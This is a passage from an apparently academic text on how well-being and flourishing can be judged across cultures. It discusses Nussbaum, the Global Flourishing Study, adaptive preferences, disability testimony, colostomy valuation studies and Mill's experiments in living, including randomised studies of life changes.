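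She considers three objections. The first is that a shared question may not have a single answer. She accepts that several answers may survive, but says that eliminating the bad ones would still be an achievement. A general answer can also take many local forms. Friends in England and in ancient Athens have different customs about visiting, but in both places they may enjoy each other's company and wish each other well. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* tries out her method by comparing Aristotle's account of friendship with a contemporary alternative.

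The second objection is that culture shapes the experiences themselves. The Epicureans thought that people crave meat because others teach them that a simple vegetarian meal is not enough. Nussbaum concedes that no experience is free of interpretation, but replies that people everywhere have similar bodies, need much the same nutrients and know that they will die. When people from different cultures discuss hunger, she adds, they usually find that they are talking about the same problem.

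Nussbaum associates the third objection with Marx: some virtues are only ways of coping with bad arrangements. Generosity with one's own money, for example, would have no place in a society without private property. Nussbaum leaves open whether such virtues belong on the list, but she suspects that abolishing property would create new problems. If Marx was right, societies could agree about a virtue because they were all at the same local optimum. They might be right to praise generosity while private property exists, but still be better off if nobody needed it.

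Nussbaum's method can show that societies face the same questions but not, by itself, that they agree on the answers. For example, if courage means responding well to danger, every society will value it, including one that sends boys out to raid their neighbours.

In 2005 the psychologists Katherine Dahlsgaard, Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman looked for agreement among influential lists of virtues from Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism, Hinduism, Athenian philosophy, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. They grouped the virtues by theme and found that six kept recurring: courage, justice, humanity, temperance, wisdom and transcendence. They concluded that a classification of human strengths need not be arbitrary.

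Some of this agreement may be a matter of wording. Athenian philosophers and modern trade unionists both praise justice, but Aristotle thought justice was compatible with slavery. "Transcendence" is especially broad. In Peterson and Seligman's handbook, published the year before, it covers religious faith, hope, gratitude, humour and the appreciation of beauty. A tradition that valued none of these would be surprising.

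The result also depends on which texts the researchers chose. Courage was the least widespread of the six virtues, and the Confucian list they used did not name it. But in the *Analects*, Confucius says that the wise are free from doubt, the humane from worry and the courageous from fear. If the researchers had started from that passage, they would have found courage in Confucianism and might have had more trouble finding justice. Nearly all the texts were written by educated men, so they may be weak evidence of what women or farm labourers admired. The eight traditions are also not independent of each other, since Christianity and Islam drew on both Judaism and Greek philosophy.

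Even genuine agreement may reflect a shared prejudice. Most of the same traditions taught that wives should obey their husbands, and several accepted slavery. If their agreement were enough to show that temperance is good for people, it would also show that obedience is good for wives.

We can distinguish a human good from the ideal of a class or culture by asking who agrees that it is good and why. Men wrote most of the texts that tell wives to obey their husbands, and men benefited from that obedience. Temperance is different because a drunkard's wife, his employer and the man himself, once sober, may all wish he drank less. Agreement is better evidence when it includes people who are burdened by the ideal and could safely reject it.

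### The Global Flourishing Study

Researchers can also ask ordinary people about their lives, instead of relying on famous texts. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of the largest survey designed for this purpose. The researchers worked with the polling company Gallup to survey 202,898 adults in 22 countries and territories on six continents, mostly in 2023. The samples were nationally representative and ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. The survey includes no low-income countries, and mainland China joined too late for the first results.

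VanderWeele and his colleagues published two average scores from 0 to 10 for each country on the Flourishing Index, one with its two questions about financial worries and one without, because they take no position here on whether financial security is part of flourishing. Some countries' rankings differed considerably between the two.

| Country | Average without the two questions | Place | Average with them | Place |
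|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 1 | 8.10 | 1 |
| Mexico | 8.19 | 2 | 7.64 | 4 |
| Israel | 8.00 | 4 | 7.87 | 2 |
| Brazil | 7.63 | 9 | 7.02 | 15 |
| India | 7.43 | 12 | 6.87 | 19 |
| United States | 7.18 | 15 | 7.11 | 12 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 18 | 7.10 | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 | 20 | 6.79 | 20 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 22 | 5.89 | 22 |

We can work out from these figures that Swedes averaged about 7.4 on the two extra questions and Brazilians about 4. Brazil scores well above Sweden without those questions and slightly below it with them. If it is unclear whether financial security should count, we should leave the comparison between Brazil and Sweden open, as we would in a partial ordering. Indonesia scores above Sweden either way.

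Even a difference that appears in both sets of results may not be a difference in how well people live. VanderWeele and his colleagues warn against reading the averages as rankings, because people may have understood the questions differently in different languages. One item is "I always act to promote good in all circumstances". Decent people might agree with this in some places, but only boastful people would in others. The researchers had scholars in several countries check the translations and ran trial interviews in every country. These checks would catch an incorrect word more easily than a difference in norms of modesty.

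People also use number scales differently: some prefer the extremes and others stay near the middle. VanderWeele and his colleagues checked whether this explained Japan's low scores by looking at questions with only two possible answers, and found the same pattern. So a preference for middling numbers can't be the whole explanation. Modesty could still be part of it, because a modest person can also say no to a yes-or-no question.

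There is some evidence that Japanese people apply different standards. They gave their physical health the lowest average rating of any country in the survey, although Japan has one of the world's longest life expectancies and compared fairly well on pain in the same survey. Japan's older population may explain some of the low rating, but people there probably also describe their health more cautiously.

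Without the financial questions, nine countries from India to the United Kingdom lie within 0.55 points of one another, so their order would mean very little if habits of answering shifted national averages by half a point. Adding one point to Japan's average would put it above the United Kingdom, but it would need more than two and a half points to match Indonesia. The published margins of error are much smaller than these shifts, usually less than a tenth of a point either way, but they allow only for chance in choosing the sample.

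Comparisons within a country avoid many of these problems, because neighbours usually share a language and answer questions in similar ways. People with jobs scored higher than unemployed people almost everywhere, but the gap was 1.5 points in the United States and less than 0.1 in Kenya. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but about 0.4 points lower in India and Tanzania. In Hong Kong, people who attended religious services more than once a week scored 2.3 points higher than those who never went, but in India the gap was only about 0.15.

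This suggests that work, marriage and religion are not equally good for people everywhere, and that their value may depend on the alternatives a society offers. But these figures don't show what causes what, since healthy people may find it easier to get a job or reach a temple. The study is following the same people over several years, which may help clarify the causes.

In *Measuring Eudaimonia With Meaning and Character*, VanderWeele also emphasises that people in middle-income countries often report more meaning, better character and better relationships than people in rich ones. He describes discussions about adding questions on these topics to the Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. This would show whether the pattern holds more widely but would not remove the problems of translation and response style.

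### The charge of individualism

The questions themselves might still express one culture's ideal. In 2008 the psychologists John Chambers Christopher and Sarah Hickinbottom argued that positive psychology takes an American picture of the self, as separate from other people and in charge of its own life, and treats it as human nature. *Dreaming The American Dream* (2008) finds the same individualism in the movement's view that self-fulfilment is the ultimate goal of life, and in its advice to improve oneself by personal effort. Cabanas (2018) connects this individualism to neoliberal ideology and suggests that positive psychology may help cause the dissatisfaction it promises to relieve.

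Marecek and Christopher (2018), in *Is Positive Psychology An Indigenous Psychology?*, contrast the American picture with a "sociocentric" one, common in South and Southeast Asia, in which people understand themselves mainly through their relationships. This difference affects how people judge whether someone's relationships are going well. The Flourishing Index measures whether a person's relationships are as satisfying as she would like. Someone with a sociocentric view might think it more important to ask whether she is a good daughter and whether her family is doing well.

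Every major flourishing questionnaire includes relationships, but this doesn't answer the criticism if the questions are only about the respondent's own satisfaction. VanderWeele and his colleagues have a better reply. They admit that Western ideas have shaped research on well-being, and they took advice from scholars around the world when they wrote their survey. They define flourishing to include the good of a person's community, and the survey has separate questions about trust, belonging and political voice. But they left the community out of the main score because they thought people would agree less about what makes a good community than about what is good for an individual. A critic of individualism could still object that the score omits much of what matters.

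The national averages give the critics little support, but they don't refute them. The United States came fifteenth or twelfth, though we might expect it to come near the top if the index rewarded people for being American. But a country can fall short of its own ideals. For example, an index of how closely families resembled those in 1950s advertisements would express an American ideal, and most American families would probably score badly on it.

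Even if the critics show that an ideal originated in America, people elsewhere may still have good reasons to adopt it. Nussbaum points out that few societies today are closed to outside influence, and that people often adopt a foreign idea because it helps with a problem they already have. A young woman in Jakarta or Chennai who wants to choose her own career need not be imitating Americans.

Ideals that put the group first deserve the same scrutiny. Suppose an eldest daughter gives up university to look after her grandparents. A researcher who asks only whether she feels fulfilled may overlook the good she does for her family and her pride in it. But what she has lost also matters, and a researcher may miss it by looking only at how well the family is doing. If her parents taught her that daughters should make such sacrifices and sons don't have to, she has some reason to doubt the ideal,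 even if she says she is content.

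## Satisfaction among people who have adapted to their circumstances

The eldest daughter who gave up university may say that she never much wanted to go. If she lost interest only after she learned that her parents would not send her, her attitude tells us little about whether university would have been good for her. Her preference may be adaptive, meaning that she came to want only what was available. Many philosophers think adaptation explains why deprived people can be content with bad lives. Some people say the same about people with serious disabilities who report that their lives are good, and many disabled people find this insulting.

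### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes, because he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them. Elster's later book chapter, also called *Sour grapes*, opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

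Elster thinks that whether an adapted desire is still a person's own depends on how it changed. Suppose two people fail to get a promotion they badly wanted. One finds the disappointment hard to live with and gradually comes to believe, without noticing the change, that the top job isn't worth having. Elster describes this as happening "behind my back". The other understands why she is frustrated and deliberately sets out to enjoy the leisure her less prestigious job allows. Elster calls this character planning and compares it to the methods of the Stoics and Buddhists. He thinks it can make her happier without making her desires any less her own.

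The results may differ too. Someone who deliberately changes what she wants usually learns to like what she has, whereas someone who adapts unknowingly tends to belittle what she can't have. Unknowing adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people want less than they could get.

Since we can rarely observe how a desire formed, Elster suggests some indirect signs. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned something about city life, or he may just have got used to it. If his preference reverses when he moves back, he had probably just got used to the city. Also, if a person knows she is free to do otherwise, necessity didn't produce her desire. The contented lawyer passes this test because she knows she could resign, but fashion or a class norm may still have shaped what she wants.

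Another sign is that someone changes how they rank the options that remain. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries should still prefer raspberries after he gives up on grapes. In Elster's other example, a civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside he comes to prefer being a guard to being a prisoner, or even to being free. If he were deliberately adjusting to having fewer options, he would have no reason to reverse his ranking.

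None of these tests requires a theory of the good life, which is an advantage, but they can't show whether an adaptation is bad for someone. A short man who has forgotten his dream of playing professional basketball may have adapted just as the fox did, and be better off for it.

Elster goes further in discussing the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10. Factories then bring them higher incomes and new desires, and their satisfaction falls to 6, but they would now rate a return to the village at only 4. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say they were better off before. Elster replies that greater autonomy is sometimes worth a loss of satisfaction, and quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought the old village life was cosy but unworthy of human beings. A hedonist need not agree, because Elster is now relying on a claim about what is good for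 people.

### Contentment among the deprived

From the 1980s, Sen argued against using happiness or satisfied desires to measure how well people live, because people adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has been poor all her life may take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems possible, because constant grief would make it harder to carry on. If we judged her life by how satisfied she was, we would underestimate her poverty.

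In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women she met in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much less content and demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

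Some of what the programme taught the women was fact, so a sceptic would be wrong to say that it only taught them new standards. A doctor can check whether a woman is malnourished, and a laboratory can test her water. The results don't depend on anyone's view of flourishing.

In *Health* (2002), Sen contrasts patients' own views of their health with doctors' observations, and warns that surveys of self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. His main example compares two Indian states. Kerala had a life expectancy of about 74 years and nearly all its young people could read, but it also had the highest rate of reported illness in India. People in Bihar, which had much less schooling and medical care, died younger but reported far less illness. Sen suggests that people with little education or access to doctors may accept treatable conditions as a normal part of life.

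The pattern appears in more than one survey. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds that reported illness has stayed well above the national average in Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Punjab and Andhra Pradesh, and far below it in Assam, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh.

These figures alone don't prove that Sen's explanation is right. People who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases, and people who see doctors more often will know about more of their illnesses. Comparing what people report with tests on the same people is more informative. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this for high blood pressure and lung disease, and found that people's reports substantially understated both. But high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so people can be unaware of it without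 having adapted to anything. The evidence that people overlook disease is therefore better than the evidence that they have lowered their standards. Reporting no illness also doesn't mean that someone is satisfied with her life.

### When is adaptation bad?

Suppose a woman in a Bihar village can't read and doesn't want to learn. She doesn't want to learn to sail either, since she lives far from the sea. A lack of opportunity may have shaped both attitudes in the same way, but only her attitude to reading seems worrying. The reason must be that we already think reading matters more than sailing. If so, we can't use the fact that she has adapted as evidence that reading is good for her.

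This circle is a serious problem if we want to conclude that the woman is badly off, but less serious if we only want to know how much we can learn from her contentment. If women in her district are content just as often in villages with dirty water as in villages with clean water, we can learn almost nothing about her water supply from her contentment. We can make this comparison without a theory of flourishing, but we need some other reason to think that dirty water is bad for her.

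The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to judge such cases without a list of goods. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that a person's well-being consists in being happy with her life, as long as her endorsement of it is informed and autonomous. Her endorsement is informed if it would survive learning the facts about her circumstances that matter to her, and autonomous if the values behind it are her own rather than a product of manipulation or oppressive upbringing. Sumner would normally start by taking people at their word, and only then look for evidence against it. If the village woman learned what reading would allow her to do, had a real chance to think about it, and still wasn't interested, he would accept her judgement.

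This leaves the final decision with her, but it is hard to say what makes an upbringing oppressive. If it is oppressive because it taught girls to want too little, Sumner needs a view about how much girls should want. He could instead call an upbringing oppressive if it stops people from questioning their values, which assumes less. But under his test, we would also set aside the contentment of someone who can't reflect on her life at all, such as the girl who grew up without language, and we still wouldn't know how badly her life is going.

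The American philosopher Serene Khader accepts that we need some idea of flourishing, and tries to assume as little as possible. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
3. We would expect her to change it in conditions that do.

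Khader's conditions apply to a woman who eats last and least in her family only if she is undernourished, has lived with scarcity or subordination, and would probably eat more if food were plentiful and her family treated her as an equal. They don't apply to a well-fed nun who chooses to fast and would go on fasting in any circumstances.

Khader points out that people who seem to have adapted may be making the best of bad options. A woman may know that she is hungry but give her husband the larger portion because the family depends on his wages. She needs more food or an income of her own, and teaching her about nutrition wouldn't help. Even if she has come to think she deserves less food, her views about marriage or religion may still be sound.

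Khader's third condition makes the claim partly testable, because we can improve people's circumstances and see whether they change their minds. The test isn't perfect, since women on an aid programme may tell its staff what they think the staff want to hear. Khader also has to assume that malnutrition is bad, though few people would dispute that.

Nussbaum's list leads to clearer judgments. If the village woman never had the chance of an education, she lacks something important whether or not she minds. However, Nussbaum wants governments to provide the opportunity and leave adults free to turn it down. She also thinks the list is supported by the fact that people who gain such opportunities seldom want to give them up. This evidence is useful and resembles Elster's test of whether a preference reverses when circumstances do. But the list itself will not persuade someone who doubts that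 reading belongs on it.

In practice, the three philosophers would probably all support offering the woman a reading class. They would disagree only if she refused, and perhaps not even then, since none of them wants to force her to attend. If we can offer people an option cheaply and let them change their minds, we may not need to decide whether their present contentment is mistaken. This approach doesn't work for most paralysed people, because nobody can give them a month of walking to compare with their present lives.

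### The testimony of disabled people

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would assume they lived badly. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that people's quality of life depended on finding a balance between body, mind and spirit and on good relationships with those around them. The interviews show that people with serious disabilities can be satisfied with their lives, but nearly half of this group did not describe their lives as good. Since the study included only disabled people, we also can't use the figure to compare their satisfaction with everyone else's.

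In *The Minority Body* (2016), the American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to explaining disabled people's satisfaction as adaptation to a misfortune. She holds that a physical disability makes someone different from most people but doesn't, by itself, make her worse off. If we reject disabled people's testimony because they must have adapted to something bad, we have assumed that their disability is bad for them, which is what they deny. A prejudiced society could use the same argument to dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay. Barnes also thinks it is unjust to give someone's word less weight because of the group she belongs to.

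The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* links the assumption that disabled people are badly off to denying disabled infants life-saving treatment and to assigning a lower value to disabled lives.

Barnes is right that we can't assume disability is bad and then use the assumption to discredit anyone who disagrees. But her critics can believe a woman in a wheelchair who says she has a good life, and still ask whether it would have been better if she could walk. Some disabled people answer that question too, by saying they would refuse a cure. A critic may reply that a woman born deaf doesn't know what she is missing, but hearing people don't know what it is like to grow up deaf. Others, especially people in chronic pain, say they would love to be cured, and if testimony counts, theirs should too. Barnes doesn't deny this, since she thinks a disability can be bad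 for a particular person.

Critics can also point to studies that follow the same people for years. In 2007 Richard Lucas used two large national surveys, one German and one British, that had recorded how satisfied people were before they became disabled.

| | German survey | British survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who became disabled | 679 | 272 |
| Average years of data before | 7.18 | 3.48 |
| Average years of data after | 7.39 | 5.31 |

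Their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If it were two points on a ten-point scale, the fall would be 0.8 to about 2.5 points.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found more recovery than Lucas did. They estimated that people regained about 30 to 50 per cent of their lost well-being, depending on how severe the disability was, though they described their calculations as illustrative. Like Lucas, they used British survey data, so the two studies may disagree more because of their statistical methods than because of differences between countries. Neither result suggests that people usually recover completely.

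This doesn't refute Barnes. People who become disabled often lose their jobs and much of their income, and they may no longer be able to get into their friends' houses. The fall in satisfaction could come largely from these losses. Lucas's data are also about people who became disabled, so they provide little evidence about people born with a disability.

But Lucas's results are hard to reconcile with the view that disabled people's satisfaction is mere adaptation. Many people's scores stayed below their starting level for years. If they had lowered their standards until they were content with anything, their scores should have returned to that level. Someone whose score falls from 8 to 7 can still truthfully say that her life is good, so Lucas's findings are also consistent with those of Albrecht and Devlieger.

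Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* concludes that the disability paradox doesn't really hold up in long-term data, because people with fewer or milder disabilities and better incomes had a higher quality of life. But the researchers measured *health-related* quality of life, and questionnaires for that usually ask about physical limitations. A paralysed woman would lose points for being unable to climb stairs even if she were delighted with her life.

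### Whose judgement counts

In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the end of the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some patients can later have it reversed, and those who do are close to the judges Mill wanted, because they have lived with and without a colostomy.

*Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared how patients and other people valued life with a colostomy. The researchers surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public over the internet. They measured these values with the time trade-off. If someone would be equally happy to live ten years with a colostomy or eight years in normal health, her value for life with a colostomy is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. A lower number means she would give up more of her life to avoid it.

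Current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than former patients did, and former patients' answers were similar to the public's. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience and relied instead on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected their lives. That would be unsurprising, since people also misremember pain and their own predictions.

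But *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), a later study, gives another possible explanation. It followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or an ileostomy, a similar operation on the small intestine. The operation was reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30. The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best.

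| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients with a permanent condition became more satisfied, while those who could hope to be rid of it did not. The two groups reported similar symptoms, so symptoms don't explain the difference. Smith and colleagues think that hope may have kept people from adjusting, perhaps because they saw no point in getting used to something temporary or kept comparing the present with a better future.

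The study was small, with only 19 permanent and 14 reversible patients giving scores at both the beginning and the end. The researchers left out scores from patients who had already had their operations reversed, 13 of them by the six-month survey. The reversible patients who remained may have been disappointed that they were still waiting. The researchers checked that the result held for patients who gave scores at both times, but the reversible patients among them were still waiting too, so the problem remains.

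If the result is right, however, the former patients in the earlier study may have remembered accurately. Their colostomies had all been reversible, so they may never have adjusted as well as people who knew theirs were permanent, which could explain why the two groups disagree.

Whose judgement should count depends partly on the decision. A woman about to have a permanent colostomy wants to know what living with it will be like, and people who have had one for several years can probably tell her best. Members of the public are likely to focus on the bag and overlook the rest of daily life.

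A health service has a harder choice, because it may use these values to compare treatments. Suppose the public's value is 0.6 and current patients' is 0.8. A treatment that spares someone ten years with a colostomy then adds the equivalent of four healthy years by the public's value, but two by the patients'. A treatment that saves the life of someone who has a colostomy, and will live with it for ten years, adds six by the public's value and eight by the patients'. Officials who use the public's value will therefore give more priority to preventing colostomies, and less to saving people who have one, than officials who use the patients' value. Current patients could reasonably complain that the public's guess about their lives had made their survival count for less.

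### Why satisfaction may rise

Before relying on the patients' value, officials should find out why it is higher. The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who distinguishes several responses to disability. People find new ways to do what they did before, such as wheeling instead of walking. He calls this adaptation, though it is quite different from what happened to Elster's fox. They may come to be satisfied with a half-mile stroll when they used to want a ten-mile ramble, which he calls coping. Or they learn to value other things, which he calls accommodation.

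Someone who can no longer walk far improves their situation by finding another way to get about. If they become satisfied with a shorter walk instead, they have lowered their expectations, though that need not be a mistake. A woman of eighty who no longer expects to run a marathon, for example, isn't deceiving herself.

A patient's score can also rise when nothing in her life has changed. As Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out in *It must be awful for them*, people who rate a health condition have to decide what the numbers mean, and patients may decide differently from everyone else. This could have affected the ladder ratings in Smith and colleagues' study. For patients with a permanent colostomy, the best life possible no longer included a normal bowel, so the top of the ladder may have moved closer to where they were, while it stayed in place for patients still expecting a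 reversal.

| Possible explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Patients live better with the condition | They go out more, work more and record better moods in daily diaries |
| They use the scale differently | They also give higher ratings to the same written descriptions of other people's lives, while their diaries stay the same |
| They have lowered their expectations | They list fewer ambitions than before, and the old ones return if the opportunity does |
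| Former patients misremember | Their present account differs from ratings they gave while they had the condition |

More than one of these could be true of the same person. Both groups in Smith and colleagues' study were more bothered by their symptoms as time went on, so being less bothered can't explain why the permanent patients became more satisfied. These patients may have become better at living with their symptoms, but without diaries or records of what they did, we can't tell this apart from a change in expectations.

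Pain seems to be different. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that pain patients gave lower values to life with pain than people without it did. The researchers had expected this, because pain has no clear outward sign and healthy people may underestimate it. If illness made people rate everything more generously, pain patients would have given higher values than the public. So we shouldn't assume patients will call every condition tolerable once they have had it long enough.

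Patients with a colostomy have usually also had a serious illness, which may itself change what they think is tolerable. Boyd and his colleagues (1990) asked for the views of rectal cancer patients who had colostomies, rectal cancer patients who had received radiotherapy and had no colostomy, doctors, and healthy people. If both groups of patients rated a colostomy more favourably than healthy people did, the experience of cancer might explain the difference.

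A better study would follow the same patients from before their operation until a year after its reversal. Researchers would collect time trade-offs and daily records of mood and activity throughout, and later ask patients what they remembered. They could then compare each patient's memories with her records and see which of her old ambitions came back. Patients with permanent colostomies have no reversal, so they would need other new opportunities, such as a job with flexible hours or a companion for long walks, before researchers could tell whether they had stopped wanting such things or had only stopped expecting them.

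## What happens when people change how they live

Giving a patient flexible hours or a companion for long walks is a small trial of another way of living. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill thought such trials could show what is good for people, and he proposed two ways to learn from them.

### Mill's judges and his experiments

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill asked how we can tell whether one pleasure is better than another in kind, rather than just greater in amount. He proposed asking people who have experienced both. If nearly all of them would refuse to give up the first for any quantity of the second, the first is better in kind. He thought these people would choose a life that uses the mind, even if it brought more discontent.

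Mill knew that some people who once loved poetry come to prefer drink. He replied that they had usually lost the capacity to enjoy poetry first, through lack of time or company. This may be true of a clerk who hasn't opened a book since he was nineteen. But without separate evidence of that loss, Mill could use the same reply to dismiss anyone who disagreed with him. Such evidence might be that the clerk can no longer follow poems he used to know by heart.

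The second proposal comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in a passage that Lee reproduces in *Experiments in Living*. Mill says there should be "different experiments of living", as long as they don't injure others, and that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". Custom may be the best way to live, but if everyone follows it, nobody will have tried anything else.

The philosopher Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, explains how such an experiment can refute a conception of the good. Her main example is Mill, whose father brought him up on Bentham's principles, according to which pleasures differ only in quantity. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He was depressed for months. He began to recover when a scene in a memoir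 moved him to tears, and Wordsworth's poems later helped him too.

The refutation has roughly four steps:

1. A conception of the good tells people what to pursue, and implies that those who pursue it successfully will find their lives worthwhile.
2. Someone sincerely lives by it.
3. By her own judgement, her life goes badly wrong.
4. The conception can't explain what went wrong or how to put it right, but a rival conception can.

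The fourth step matters because a bad year doesn't refute anything by itself. Mill thought Bentham had neglected feeling and imagination, and Mill got better when he cultivated them. But he might have recovered anyway, and his strict childhood or overwork might explain the crisis. A follower of Bentham could also say that Mill had merely discovered how much pleasure he got from reading Wordsworth.

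Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal this kind of experiment in living is. Only Mill could report that his aims no longer moved him. The experiment also requires a crisis, which someone living contentedly by a mistaken ideal may never have.

### When trying a life changes the judge

Another weakness of Mill's judges, which Paul's work on transformative experience highlights, is that living a different life may change the standards by which a person judges it. If a lawyer becomes a teacher and says five years later that teaching is better, she may have discovered its merits or just got used to it.

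We can partly separate these explanations by comparing people who move in opposite directions. Suppose 80 per cent of lawyers who become teachers prefer teaching. If 80 per cent of teachers who become lawyers prefer the law, most people are probably coming to like whatever they end up doing. If only 20 per cent prefer the law, both groups favour teaching, which habit can't explain.

But people choose whether to change how they live. The lawyers who became teachers probably disliked the law to begin with, and those who hated teaching may have gone back to law before anyone asked how they felt. To rule out both possibilities, researchers need to leave the choice partly to chance.

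### Changes decided by chance

In *Heads or Tails*, the American economist Levitt (2021) invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on his website. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), their decisions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour. People tossed the coin more than 20,000 times. Nobody had to follow the result, but people whose toss favoured a change were more likely to make one. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decision six months later than people whose toss favoured staying as they were.

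Levitt compared people by how the coin landed, because happier people may be readier to make changes. Suppose 50 per cent of those told to change do so, and 30 per cent of those told not to change do so anyway, and the first group is on average 0.4 points happier. The coin has then caused 20 people in every hundred to change. If it affected happiness in no other way, those people gained an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 points.

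This is good evidence that undecided people tend to be too cautious, a bias that the reversal test was also meant to expose. It is much weaker evidence about the lawyer, who isn't undecided. Levitt also relied on volunteers who answered his later surveys. He measured only their own happiness and satisfaction with the decision, not the happiness of a partner they had left.

Between 1994 and 1998, the American government's Moving to Opportunity programme held a lottery among 4,604 poor families in public housing in five cities. One group won vouchers that they could use only in areas with little poverty, another won ordinary housing vouchers, and a third group got no voucher. About half of the first group used their vouchers to move.

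In 2012, Jens Ludwig and colleagues reported on how the adults were doing 10 to 15 years later. They measured subjective well-being by asking people whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Moving to an area with a poverty rate 13 percentage points lower raised reported well-being by as much as the usual gap between people whose incomes differ by $13,000 a year. That is a large effect, since families who won nothing had an average income of about $20,000. The adults who moved didn't become more financially self-sufficient, so a government that looked only at their earnings would have missed the benefit. The gain also lasted over a decade, so people had not simply got used to their new surroundings.

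But one question about happiness can't show whether a whole family is living well, because a mother could truthfully say she was happier while her son was doing worse. In 2014 Ronald Kessler and colleagues compared children whose families had won vouchers with children whose families had won nothing. Girls had lower rates of depression if their families had won ordinary vouchers, but boys had higher rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder if their families had won the vouchers for areas with little poverty.

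Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied a smaller change in an experiment published in 2020. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. Their subjective well-being, which combined answers on topics such as happiness, life satisfaction and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is two points on a ten-point scale, that is less than a fifth of a point. The people who deactivated also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

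After the experiment, people who had deactivated their Facebook accounts used Facebook less than the others did and valued it less. They may have learned something from the month away, or the habit may just have weakened. They had also left while most of their friends stayed, so the experiment couldn't show what life would be like if everyone left.

### Why nobody finds the better custom alone

Suppose each person's life at the lawyer's firm is worth 5 when everyone works long hours. Someone who cuts her hours alone loses the interesting cases and finds nobody else free in the evenings, so her life is worth 3. If everyone cut their hours, each life would be worth 8, so the firm is at a local optimum.

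Suppose that a thousand lawyers at a thousand such firms each try shorter hours alone, and all correctly report that their lives got worse. They have tried both lives, as Mill's judges must, and they unanimously prefer long hours. But they would have given the same reports if a firm where everyone worked short hours gave each person a life worth only 4. So no number of people trying shorter hours alone can tell us whether they would be better off if everyone at their firm did it together.

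When some lawyers switch to short hours together, the result depends on how the value of each way of life changes as others switch. Let *p* be the share of a lawyer's colleagues who work short hours. Suppose a life with short hours is worth 3 + 5*p*, rising with *p* because more people are free in the evenings, and a life with long hours is worth 5 + *p*, rising because there is less competition for the best cases.

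| Colleagues working short hours | Worth of short hours | Worth of long hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| 40% | 5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| All | 8 | 6 |

A lawyer does better by working long hours if fewer than half of her colleagues work short ones, so a small movement will tend to collapse. Once more than half work short hours, even ambitious lawyers have a reason to join them. When the share is between 40 and 50 per cent, those working short hours are better off than under the old custom, but each would do better still by returning to long hours, so they need some way of holding one another to the plan.

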